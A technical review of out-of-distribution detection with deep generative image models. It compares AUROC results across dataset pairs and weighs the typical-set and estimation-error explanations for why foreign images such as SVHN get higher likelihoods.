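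| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.81 | 0.04 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.76 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 | 0.28 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.64 |
| TinyImageNet against SVHN | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.04 / 0.87 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.81 |

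In every row, the four one-sided results fall on the same side of 0.5. SVHN images tend to get higher likelihoods than the training images under all the models, whatever the training set. When the models are trained on either CelebA or CIFAR-10, images from the other dataset tend to get lower likelihoods than the training images. The models thus rank the two datasets in each pair in the same order, but differ in how cleanly their likelihoods separate them.

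The one-sided test puts a CelebA face and a CIFAR-10 image in the wrong order 12% of the time under PixelCNN++ and 36% of the time under the smaller VAE. The two-sided AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. The one-sided result shows that the smaller VAE tends to give faces somewhat lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. The likelihoods of faces must also vary less, so that many of them lie closer to the median than those of CIFAR-10 images do.

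The two VAEs differ only in the length of their code, but their AUROCs differ by 0.12 on the one-sided test and 0.14 on the two-sided test, about half the full range across the four models. As with letters and digits, the best model depends on the foreign dataset. PixelCNN++ has the highest two-sided AUROC for faces and the lowest for house numbers.

An appendix to the study reports wider gaps between the larger VAE and a smaller PixelCNN++, both trained on CIFAR-10, on further foreign datasets that include black-and-white ones. The two-sided AUROC under the VAE is 0.42 on MNIST, 0.36 on FashionMNIST and 0.46 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Under PixelCNN++ it is 1.00 on all three. The small PixelCNN++ gives practically all of these images a higher likelihood than any CIFAR-10 photograph, so a two-sided test detects them. Under the VAE, their likelihoods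 are much closer to those of the photographs.

The smaller PixelCNN++ has a two-sided AUROC of 0.64 for faces, compared with 0.77 for the full-sized model in the table, and 0.79 for house numbers, compared with 0.69.

None of the four models did much better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 from the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it. The AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.59 across both tests. Both datasets were drawn from the same larger collection, so they differ in what the pictures show but hardly at all in how they were gathered and processed.

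### Twenty pairs under a flow, a diffusion model and a VAE

In 2024, Dauncey and colleagues trained a Glow, a diffusion model and a VAE on each of five colour datasets, then used the typicality test to evaluate each model on the other four. For the diffusion model, they used the final-step term instead of the full likelihood. Each table cell gives the single-image AUROC under Glow, the diffusion model and the VAE, in that order.

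| Trained on | SVHN | CelebA | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.44 |
| CelebA | 0.87 / 0.94 / 0.57 | – | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.88 / 0.48 |
| GTSRB | 0.35 / 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.39 / 0.37 | – | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.65 | – | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.50 |
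| ImageNet32 | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.29 / 0.28 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.49 | – |

Glow and the diffusion model mostly agree. Their AUROCs differ by less than 0.08 on 16 of the 20 pairs. The other four are the pairs with GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, as the training dataset, where the differences range from 0.12 to 0.26. The largest difference is for GTSRB against CelebA, where the AUROC is 0.65 under Glow and 0.39 under the diffusion model. This means the test usually scores a face as more suspicious than a traffic sign under Glow, but less suspicious under the diffusion model. When GTSRB is the out-of-distribution dataset instead, the two models' AUROCs differ by at most 0.03.

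Glow and the diffusion model can agree and both be wrong. When trained on ImageNet32, both score faces as more typical than new ImageNet32 images (0.29 and 0.28), and both make the same mistake when trained on CIFAR-10.

The VAE's AUROCs all lie between 0.34 and 0.65, even on the SVHN-trained pairs that the other two models separate almost perfectly. The VAE's samples had roughly the right colours but little recognisable content, and Dauncey and colleagues concluded that the quality of a model's fit is the main factor in how well it detects out-of-distribution data. All three models come within 0.1 of each other on only three pairs, and none does well on any of them: CIFAR-10 against GTSRB, ImageNet32 against GTSRB, and ImageNet32 against CIFAR-10.

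Larger batches change which pairs divide Glow and the diffusion model. (The published VAE figures for batches of five duplicate those of the diffusion model, apparently by mistake, so only its single-image results are usable.)

| Pair | Glow, 1 image | Diffusion, 1 image | Glow, 5 images | Diffusion, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB against SVHN | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GTSRB against CelebA | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
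| GTSRB against CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| GTSRB against ImageNet32 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

With batches of five images, the disagreement about GTSRB against ImageNet32 nearly disappears because both models now detect almost every out-of-distribution batch. On the last two pairs, the models' AUROCs now differ by more than 0.1. The diffusion model's verdict on GTSRB against CelebA reverses because single faces cluster more tightly around the training average than single signs do, but larger batches reveal a difference between the averages of the two datasets. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the diffusion model's AUROC stays near 0.3, which suggests that the averages of those two datasets nearly coincide.

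Scoring with a different term of the diffusion model's bound can change the AUROC as much as switching to Glow. Dauncey and colleagues also scored batches of five with terms from noisier steps. For GTSRB against CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the first of the thousand noise steps to 0.88 at step 8, 0.97 at step 64 (almost the same as Glow's) and 1.00 at step 512. For GTSRB against SVHN, it fell from 0.79 at the first step to 0.48 at step 64. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 at all four steps.

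### Different verdicts within one model family

Across studies, two models of the same type can disagree as much as two of different types, for example on CelebA against CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CelebA and found that the likelihood histograms of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peak at almost the same value. When they scored whole test sets as single batches, the out-of-distribution images were closer to the training average than new CelebA images were, so a threshold low enough to flag the out-of-distribution set would also have flagged the CelebA images. The histograms overlapped less under their PixelCNN and VAE, so they concluded that detection depends on the model as well as the data.

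On the same pair, Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model has an AUROC of 0.77 for single images and 0.91 for batches of five. The rise with batch size shows that CIFAR-10 is not in this model's blind spot. The coincidence that Nalisnick and colleagues found is therefore specific to their trained model and not inevitable with the Glow architecture.

Results vary more widely among VAEs. On the same pair, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports two-sided AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.76 for its VAEs, while the VAE of Dauncey and colleagues has a typicality AUROC of 0.47. The largest gap between these VAEs, 0.38, exceeds any difference between Glow and diffusion in the single-image grid.

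*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* reported typicality results for diffusion models in 2025. On single images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.53 under an earlier diffusion model and 0.71 and 0.74 under two new ones, which split each image into coarse and fine components and model them in sequence. These figures use a bound on the full likelihood, whereas the diffusion model of Dauncey and colleagues scores 0.90 on the same pair using only the final-step term. The earlier model and the two new ones reach 2.49, 2.36 and 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so among these three, the models that fit better also detect better. Among Just and Ghosal's flows on FashionMNIST, however, the best-fitting model was the worst detector.

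Even the simplest model, a fitted Gaussian, has produced opposite results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The Gaussian in *Further Analysis* has a one-sided AUROC of 0.02, so an SVHN image almost always gets a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image. Just and Ghosal also fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10 but got an AUROC of 1.0 in the correct direction, with an average log-likelihood of 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and about −199,000 for SVHN. Their two MAFs also reached 1.0. A maximum-likelihood Gaussian has no architecture choices or random initialisation. The mean and covariance of the training images determine it completely, so two such fits to the same pixel values must agree. The two groups must have differed in how they prepared the images or carried out the fit.

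### The two most tested pairs

Enough studies have tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-10 against CelebA to compare results over several years. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.105 for log-likelihood and 0.790 for typicality on the SVHN pair, and 0.496 for log-likelihood and 0.421 for typicality on the CelebA pair. All four have 95% confidence intervals, or similar intervals, less than 0.02 wide.

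Results for the one-sided test on SVHN mostly agree. The AUROC lies between 0.02 and 0.16 under the four models of *Further Analysis*, and the cascaded diffusion paper lists older results of 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++. In 2026, Kim and Yoon also found extremely low AUROCs under Glow for likelihood-only tests whenever the training data had higher entropy than the foreign data. Just and Ghosal's results are the exception. Results for the typicality test on the same pair vary much more, with single-image AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.90 among the diffusion models alone. The one-sided AUROC stays low as long as most house numbers have higher likelihoods than most photographs. The typicality AUROC also depends on how far the house numbers' likelihoods lie above the average, relative to the spread of the photographs' likelihoods on both sides of it.

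For CelebA, even the one-sided verdict is uncertain. *The Signal in the Noise* reports an AUROC of 0.496, which is close to chance at identifying the faces, while PixelCNN++ reached 0.88 in 2020. The typicality and two-sided results range from 0.34 under the diffusion model of Dauncey and colleagues to 0.77 under PixelCNN++. According to *The Signal in the Noise*, typicality can fail when the two likelihood distributions overlap strongly, particularly if the out-of-distribution one is more concentrated. This is the case for this pair, so small changes in the position or width of either distribution can push the AUROC to either side of 0.5.

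### Agreement about single images

Models that give different verdicts on a pair of datasets can still rank individual images in nearly the same order. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under each of several networks. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

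| | PixelCNN++ | iGPT | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | – | 0.75 | not given in the text | −0.07 |
| iGPT | 0.75 | – | 0.49 | −0.02 |

iGPT is a transformer that predicts an image piece by piece. I-JEPA and DINOv2 are not generative models at all: they learn features for other tasks, and Lu and colleagues derived a density-like score from how strongly the features respond to small changes in the image. The correlation of 0.89 is especially striking because the diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet and not on CIFAR-10. DINOv2 is the exception, which Lu and colleagues attribute partly to the enlargement of the small CIFAR-10 images to the size it requires. On ImageNet images its order correlated with those of the diffusion model and I-JEPA at about 0.54 to 0.57.

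These correlations are compatible with the disagreements above, because they describe the order of images within CIFAR-10 and don't directly measure where faces or letters would fall in it. If two models put all the images of a dataset pair in the same order, their one-sided AUROCs would be equal, because the AUROC depends only on order. Their typicality AUROCs could still differ, because the typicality test uses distances from an average.

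For example, suppose one model assigns three training images 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 bits per dimension (average 3.5), and another assigns them 3.0, 3.1 and 5.0 (average 3.7). Both assign 2.9 to a foreign image. The four images are in the same order under both models, with the foreign image lowest, so the one-sided AUROC is 0 under both. Under the first model, the foreign image is farther from the average than every training image, so the typicality AUROC is 1. Under the second, the training image at 5.0 is farther from the average than the foreign image, so the typicality AUROC is 2/3.

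## The view that the test is at fault

One explanation attributes the reversals to the one-sided test rather than the models. The test treats a high likelihood as a sign that an image belongs to the training distribution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, a distribution produces almost no samples from the places where its density is highest, so an image can have a very high likelihood even though the distribution would almost never produce it. According to the typical set hypothesis, this is true of SVHN's house numbers under a model trained on CIFAR-10, so a detector should check whether an image is typical rather than whether it is likely.

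### The typical set of a Gaussian

For a small number ε, the typical set of a distribution p consists of the sequences of N outcomes whose average negative log-probability comes within ε of the entropy H(p):

H(p) − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H(p) + ε

If the outcomes are independent draws from p, this average converges to H(p) by the law of large numbers. The typical set therefore has probability above 1 − ε for large enough N.

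A single image is a sequence of length one, which leaves nothing to average over unless the image itself consists of many independent parts. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions meets that condition, because one sample from it amounts to d independent draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues work this case out. In nats, with ‖x‖ for the distance from the centre,

−log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + ‖x‖²/2

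H(p) = (d/2) log 2π + d/2

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the negative log-density at x minus the entropy is (‖x‖² − d)/2, so a point is typical when its squared distance from the centre is close to d. These points form a thin shell of radius √d.

For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the radius is 55.4. A sample's distance from the centre has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically all samples lie between 53 and 58. The centre is the mode, the point of highest density, and its log-density is 1,536 nats (39 standard deviations) above the samples' average. Samples almost never come near it because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, while the density at the centre is only 2^2216 times the density on the shell. The probability that a sample falls within half the shell's radius is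 therefore below 2^−856.

Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density, yet samples from the Gaussian never look like it. A one-sided test would rank the grey image as the least suspicious input.

### High likelihood without samples

Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that deep generative models behave in the same way. They note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. They also note that nobody has seen a model trained on FashionMNIST generate an all-black image, even though that image has the highest density of any input tested on the model.

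A rough count shows how a model can assign a high likelihood to house-number images and still never generate them. SVHN's entropy is at most about 2.06 bits per dimension, or 6,300 bits per image, so there are at most about 2^6300 typical house-number images. The 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives each of them a probability of about 2^−7300, so their total probability is at most about 2^−1000. A single house-number image is far more probable under the model than a single photograph, but photographs outnumber house-number images by an even larger factor. The count is crude because it gives every house-number image the average log-likelihood.

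A model's samples can't show whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 also has a high density at house numbers, and supporters of the hypothesis differ on this. Nalisnick and colleagues write about the model's typical set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* describes the argument in terms of the typical set of the training distribution, which is a stronger claim. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the stronger claim because they think the true source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number.

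Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, had already used the Gaussian shell to warn against likelihoods, but they thought it premature to make it the only explanation. They doubted it because of their results with WAIC, a score that takes the average log-likelihood over several separately trained models and subtracts its variance. In a Gaussian toy example, WAIC is highest at the centre, as likelihood is, so it should miss the same out-of-distribution images. Yet it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly, while the likelihood of a single Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075. However, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the WAIC result with five Glow models of their own, and *The Signal in the Noise* measured an AUROC of 0.33 for WAIC on the same pair in 2026.

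If the hypothesis is right, a two-sided test should correct the verdicts on the reversed pairs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tests on single images, using the same trained models.

| Pair | Model | One-sided AUROC | Typicality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Glow | 0.91 | 0.85 |
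| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | VAE | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The typicality test does much better than the one-sided test on the first pair and somewhat better on CelebA against CIFAR-10, where the one-sided test's verdict was also reversed. Elsewhere it does slightly worse, because testing for high likelihoods as well makes it somewhat less sensitive to low ones. The one-sided test had the better average rank across all the pairs in the study.

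The hypothesis still guides new work. *SCOPED* (2025), which proposes a detector for diffusion models, defines out-of-distribution points as those that are not typical.

### The coin-flip objection

The usual argument for the typical set is that it is small yet contains nearly all the probability, so anything outside it is suspect. Zhang and colleagues object that many other sets have both properties. Their example is a long run of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

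If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is flipped 100 times, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10^−13, but it is not typical. A particular sequence with 75 heads, such as 75 heads followed by 25 tails, has a probability of only about 4 × 10^−25. Replacing that sequence in the typical set with 100 heads produces a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. A test based on the new set would classify 100 heads as normal and the removed sequence as foreign.

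Repeating such swaps leads to the smallest set that holds a given share of the probability. It contains the sequences with the most heads, which are exactly the ones that a one-sided likelihood test accepts. If the goal were a small set with high probability, the one-sided test would be the better choice. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest high-probability set, though its size is of the same order. Zhang and colleagues note that the typical set differs in that its members are nearly equally probable, and they see no reason why a detector should need that.

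Still, most people would rightly be suspicious of 100 heads. Suppose that one coin in a million has heads on both sides. After 100 heads, the odds are about three million to one that this is such a coin. People are suspicious because they know of another source that always produces this outcome. Seventy-five heads followed by 25 tails also looks deliberately arranged, but a typicality test passes it. The coin example therefore shows only that probability theory alone doesn't single out the typicality test. The test is still a good choice if the foreign sources one expects tend to produce images of unusually high likelihood, as SVHN does under most models trained on CIFAR-10.

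### The fitted-Gaussian argument

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* defends deep models by showing that a much simpler model fails in the same way. Wang and co-authors fitted a Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and it had a one-sided AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN. Because this failure occurred without a deep network, deep networks can't be responsible for it. They suggest that the counterintuitive behaviour of high-dimensional probability may explain the failures better than any defect of deep models.

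Under a Gaussian, likelihood depends only on distance from the centre, after each direction is rescaled by its spread. The Gaussian's AUROC of 0.02 therefore means that if one house-number image and one CIFAR-10 photograph are picked at random, the house number lies closer to the centre 98% of the time, as the typical set hypothesis predicts.

The same Gaussian contains enough information to tell the two datasets apart. When Wang and co-authors replaced the likelihood with a white-noise test, which looks for leftover correlations between pixels, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.02 to 0.95. They conclude that a failed likelihood test does not clearly show that the model is badly calibrated.

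They also constructed a case in which foreign images should get the higher likelihood. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution. To make foreign images, they set half of the 64 numbers in the VAE's hidden code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian prior. These images had a higher density under the VAE, and a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 ordinary samples from the VAE correctly gave them higher likelihoods.

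The fitted Gaussian is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks, for two reasons. First, a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so its high likelihood for house numbers may also be an error. If so, the fault lies with the models, not the test. The VAE experiment shows that foreign data can truly be more likely than the training data, but it doesn't show that house numbers are. Second, Just and Ghosal fitted a Gaussian that separated the same two datasets perfectly in the right direction, and no one has explained why the results differ.

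### Photographs have no thin shell

The Gaussian's shell is thin because its coordinates are independent, so their deviations largely cancel. A distribution of photographs need not have such a shell. Wang and co-authors know of concentration results for only two classes of distribution: log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and fall away from it much as a Gaussian does, and stationary ergodic processes, which are sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be estimated from any one long stretch. Natural images fit neither class. One photograph may be mostly plain sky and another mostly leaves, and averaging over the pixels within each does not remove the difference between them.

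The typicality test's results show that CIFAR-10 is far from a thin shell. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.018 bits per dimension. SVHN's average score under Glow is about 1.0 bits per dimension from the training average, so if CIFAR-10's scores were as concentrated as the Gaussian's, a single SVHN image would differ from that average by more than fifty standard deviations. But the test flagged only 42% of SVHN batches of two, which implies that the scores of single CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of very roughly 0.55 bits per dimension, thirty times the Gaussian figure.

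In *The Signal in the Noise*, the most and least likely images in the combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets both came from CIFAR-10. The images that the typicality test scored as most atypical were CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds. Morningstar and colleagues saw a similar pattern under Glow in 2020, with false alarms split between images with uniform backgrounds and images with noisy ones.

Morningstar and colleagues also derived a bound that shows why the spread matters. For a model m and batches of M images from the training source p, the probability that a batch's average score differs from H(p) by at least ε is at most

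[KL(p ‖ m)² + Var(log m(x)) / M] / ε²

where the variance is over images from p. Large batches shrink the variance term, but for single images it counts in full. A model that fits the data perfectly can therefore still raise false alarms unless ε is wide, and a wide ε lets more foreign images through. The bound itself covers only false alarms and gives no guarantee that the test will catch anything.

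The concept of a typical set is better justified for batches, because the sequence in its definition is then a sequence of images, and the law of large numbers applies to independent images however complicated each one is. Most detectors, however, have to classify one image at a time.

### The annulus test

Flows allow a more direct check of typicality. If a flow fits its training data, the vectors z that it computes from in-distribution images should look like samples from a standard Gaussian, so they should lie near the shell of radius √d. The annulus test of Choi and colleagues flags an image when its vector is too far inside or outside that shell.

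The test worked poorly from the start. Under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its single-image AUROC was 0.74 for SVHN, but only 0.23 for CelebA and 0.12 for ImageNet32. So the vectors of faces and of ImageNet32 photographs tended to lie closer to the shell than those of CIFAR-10 itself. Choi and colleagues found that Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, all below the expected 55.4. Even 54 is two standard deviations below that. They called this result for CIFAR-10 "quite disturbing" because it means the training data lie outside the typical set of the model's own Gaussian.

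Nalisnick and colleagues ran a version of the annulus test on batches, setting its threshold on held-out images the same way they did for their typicality test. The table compares the share of batches from other datasets that each test flagged under the same Glow models.

| Pair | Annulus, 2 images | Typicality, 2 images | Annulus, 25 images | Typicality, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
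| FashionMNIST against NotMNIST | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet against SVHN | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The annulus test and the typicality test are built on the same idea, but they give different verdicts on the same images under the same trained model. The annulus test never flags a batch of digits at any batch size tried, while the typicality test flags every batch of 25. On letters in batches of two, however, the annulus test performs far better.

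The two tests differ because the annulus test uses only one part of a flow's log-likelihood, the Gaussian log-density of z, and leaves out the volume term. An actual Gaussian has no volume term, so in that case the tests measure the same thing. Nalisnick and colleagues were surprised by the failure on MNIST and suggested that the volume term contains information that the annulus test does not use.

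Morningstar and colleagues found that adding the two parts can also lose information. Nalisnick and colleagues had described the overlapping likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 under Glow as a fundamental limitation of likelihoods from deep models. When Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two parts against each other for their own Glow model, the CIFAR-10 images separated easily from the faces, even though the sums overlapped. This result supports the view that the test is at fault, but it also means an image can be typical by one measure and atypical by another.

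*Further Analysis* describes an extreme case for the Gaussian, in which a d-dimensional vector repeats the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2. The vector's distance from the centre is exactly √d, so an annulus test classifies it as perfectly typical, but no Gaussian sample would repeat the same two numbers throughout.

### Each model has its own typical set

Disagreement between models is unsurprising on the typical set view. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues checks whether a batch could have come from one particular model. NotMNIST letters have typical scores under the PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and atypical ones under the Glow and the VAE. These results do not contradict each other, because each concerns a different model. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that some models may have likelihoods that discriminate reliably, and left identifying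 those models to future work.

This answer is incomplete for someone who wants to know whether a picture shows clothing, because that person cares about the model only as a stand-in for the source of the data. If all three models had learned the distribution of FashionMNIST exactly, they would share one typical set and give the same verdict on letters. Their verdicts differ, so at least one model has learned the distribution wrongly, and the typical set hypothesis does not identify which one or explain why.

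The test's answer is doubtful even on the narrower question of whether the batch came from this model. A PixelCNN trained on clothing presumably doesn't generate batches of letters, yet the test passes 99% of them. A typical score is necessary but not sufficient for a large batch to have come from the model, as the repeating vector shows.

The test's results also depend too heavily on its reference value. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, the test flagged 78% of SVHN batches of two when the reference came from training images, but 29% when it came from generated images. Nalisnick and colleagues expected generated images to become a better reference as models captured the true data distribution more closely, which implies that at least part of the problem is the models' fit.

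## The view that the model's estimate is at fault

When house numbers get a high likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10, either the true distribution of CIFAR-10 has a high density at such images, or the model assigns density where the true distribution has little or none. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the model is wrong, and attributed the reversals to estimation error, the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the true distribution of the data. If they are right, the one-sided test would work for pairs like this one given a correct model.

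### No single score detects everything

A test reduces each image to a single score, and many different images share the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that any test that scores one image at a time therefore fails on some foreign distribution, even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the training distribution. Such a foreign distribution produces every score exactly as often as the training distribution does, but spreads probability differently among images that share a score. At any threshold, the test flags the same share of foreign images as of training images, so its AUROC is 0.5.

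They illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. One foreign distribution is made by drawing points from the Gaussian and flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. Another is made by moving each point around the centre, at a fixed distance, until it reaches the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. Neither operation changes a point's distance from the centre, so a likelihood test can't separate either distribution from the original. Larger batches don't help the typicality test, because a batch's average log-likelihood also has the same distribution in all three cases.

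Another score, the difference between the two coordinates, would easily detect the points on the diagonal, because it is always zero for them and almost never zero for the Gaussian. But if the foreign points were Gaussian samples with 1,000 added to both coordinates, this score couldn't distinguish them from the original Gaussian, while the likelihood test would flag every point. Every score misses some foreign sources, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that a claim about a detector means little unless it specifies which sources matter. The likelihoods of two generative models are two different scores, so the theorem allows them to miss different sources. It doesn't establish whether any real image dataset is one of those sources.

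Zhang and colleagues add that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the likelihood test is no better than chance. This is true of their two constructed distributions, whose likelihoods match the Gaussian's exactly, but not in general. They reason that the typicality test only shifts and scales the scores, but it also takes an absolute value, so very high and very low likelihoods both count as atypical. Suppose that training images score evenly between 3 and 4 bits per dimension, and that half the foreign images score 2 and the other half 5. The likelihood test then has an AUROC of 0.5, and the typicality test has an AUROC of 1.

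### The argument from support

Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the true source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. House numbers would then lie outside the source's support, the set of outcomes it can produce, and have zero density. A correct model would give them a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and the one-sided test would detect every one. Under this assumption, the high likelihood of SVHN images must be the model's mistake. A change of coordinates can reorder positive densities, but it would not affect this argument because zero density stays zero.

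Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem favour an explanation based on entropy, but they accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, because real models give foreign images finite likelihoods.

Finite likelihoods are weak evidence by themselves, though. A flow built on a Gaussian gives every image some density, however well it has learned the data. Maximum-likelihood training also favors models that spread their probability too widely, because a model that gave zero density to images the training source can produce would have an infinite KL(p ‖ m). An explanation must account for why house numbers get more density than photographs, not just why they get any.

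Zhang and colleagues also argue from the opposite assumption, that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. No test could then separate the two perfectly, which they find implausible for such different images. But the overlap might be too small to matter. For the best possible test, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed SVHN images add up to no more than the probability that the source of CIFAR-10 produces an image in SVHN's support. If that probability were 2^-1000, a test could make errors so rarely that nobody would ever see one.

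The assumption of separate supports is untestable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. No finite sample can show that an outcome has probability zero, and the difference between zero and almost zero is crucial here. Suppose that the entropies of SVHN and CIFAR-10 equal the scores quoted earlier, 2.057 and 2.37 bits per dimension. There would be roughly 2^6320 typical house-number images, and a typical photograph would have a probability of about 2^−7280. If the source of CIFAR-10 produced house numbers with a total probability of just 2^−960, spread evenly among them, each would be as probable as a photograph. The one-sided test would then fail, even though it is perfect under a correct model when the total probability is zero. Intuition about what CIFAR-10 could contain cannot distinguish 2^−960 from zero.

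### How a small error can reverse a verdict

As the rough count of house-number images showed, a model can give such images high likelihoods without ever generating them. Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to show how small an error is enough. Suppose that the training source produces one million different images with equal probability, and that a foreign source produces 10,000 others. A perfect model gives each training image a probability of 10^−6 and each foreign image zero. Now move 1% of the probability from the training images to the foreign ones:

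each training image: 0.99 / 10^6 = 0.99 × 10^−6

each foreign image: 0.01 / 10^4 = 1.00 × 10^−6

The model now assigns every foreign image a higher probability than every training image, so the one-sided test ranks every pair in the wrong order. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still correct, and the average log-likelihood of new training images has fallen by only 0.01 nats, from −13.816 to −13.826.

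The foreign images' log-likelihood is also only about 0.01 nats higher, whereas SVHN's is about 3,300 bits higher than CIFAR-10's under the 2018 Glow. A small amount of misplaced probability can produce a larger gap if it is spread over fewer foreign images. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, the same 1% makes each about a hundred times as probable as a training image. Zhang and colleagues think that real datasets may differ greatly in how many possible images they cover, because many more combinations of pixel values form a texture than a smooth surface. As an extreme example, only 2^24 of the 2^24576 possible 32 by 32 colour images are a single colour throughout.

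For continuous densities, volume takes the place of the number of images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a model made of two distant Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud is wide in two directions and thin in the third, while the foreign cloud is wide in only one direction and holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The density is still higher at the centre of the foreign cloud than at the centre of the main one if the thin width is less than about δ times the wide one. With more dimensions, a smaller difference in each is enough. If the foreign cloud is half as wide as the main one in each of 1,000 directions, its central density is higher even if it holds only 2^−999 of the probability.

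Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The one-sided AUROC rose from very low to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. This is consistent with the SVHN images lying in a thin region of high density, since a little noise would push them out of it. But the experiment can't show that the region is unusually thin, because Kim and Yoon left the in-distribution images clean. They attribute the change to the noise raising the entropy of the out-of-distribution data.

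A model that generates good images can still be a poor detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They scored images by its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on pictures of textures.

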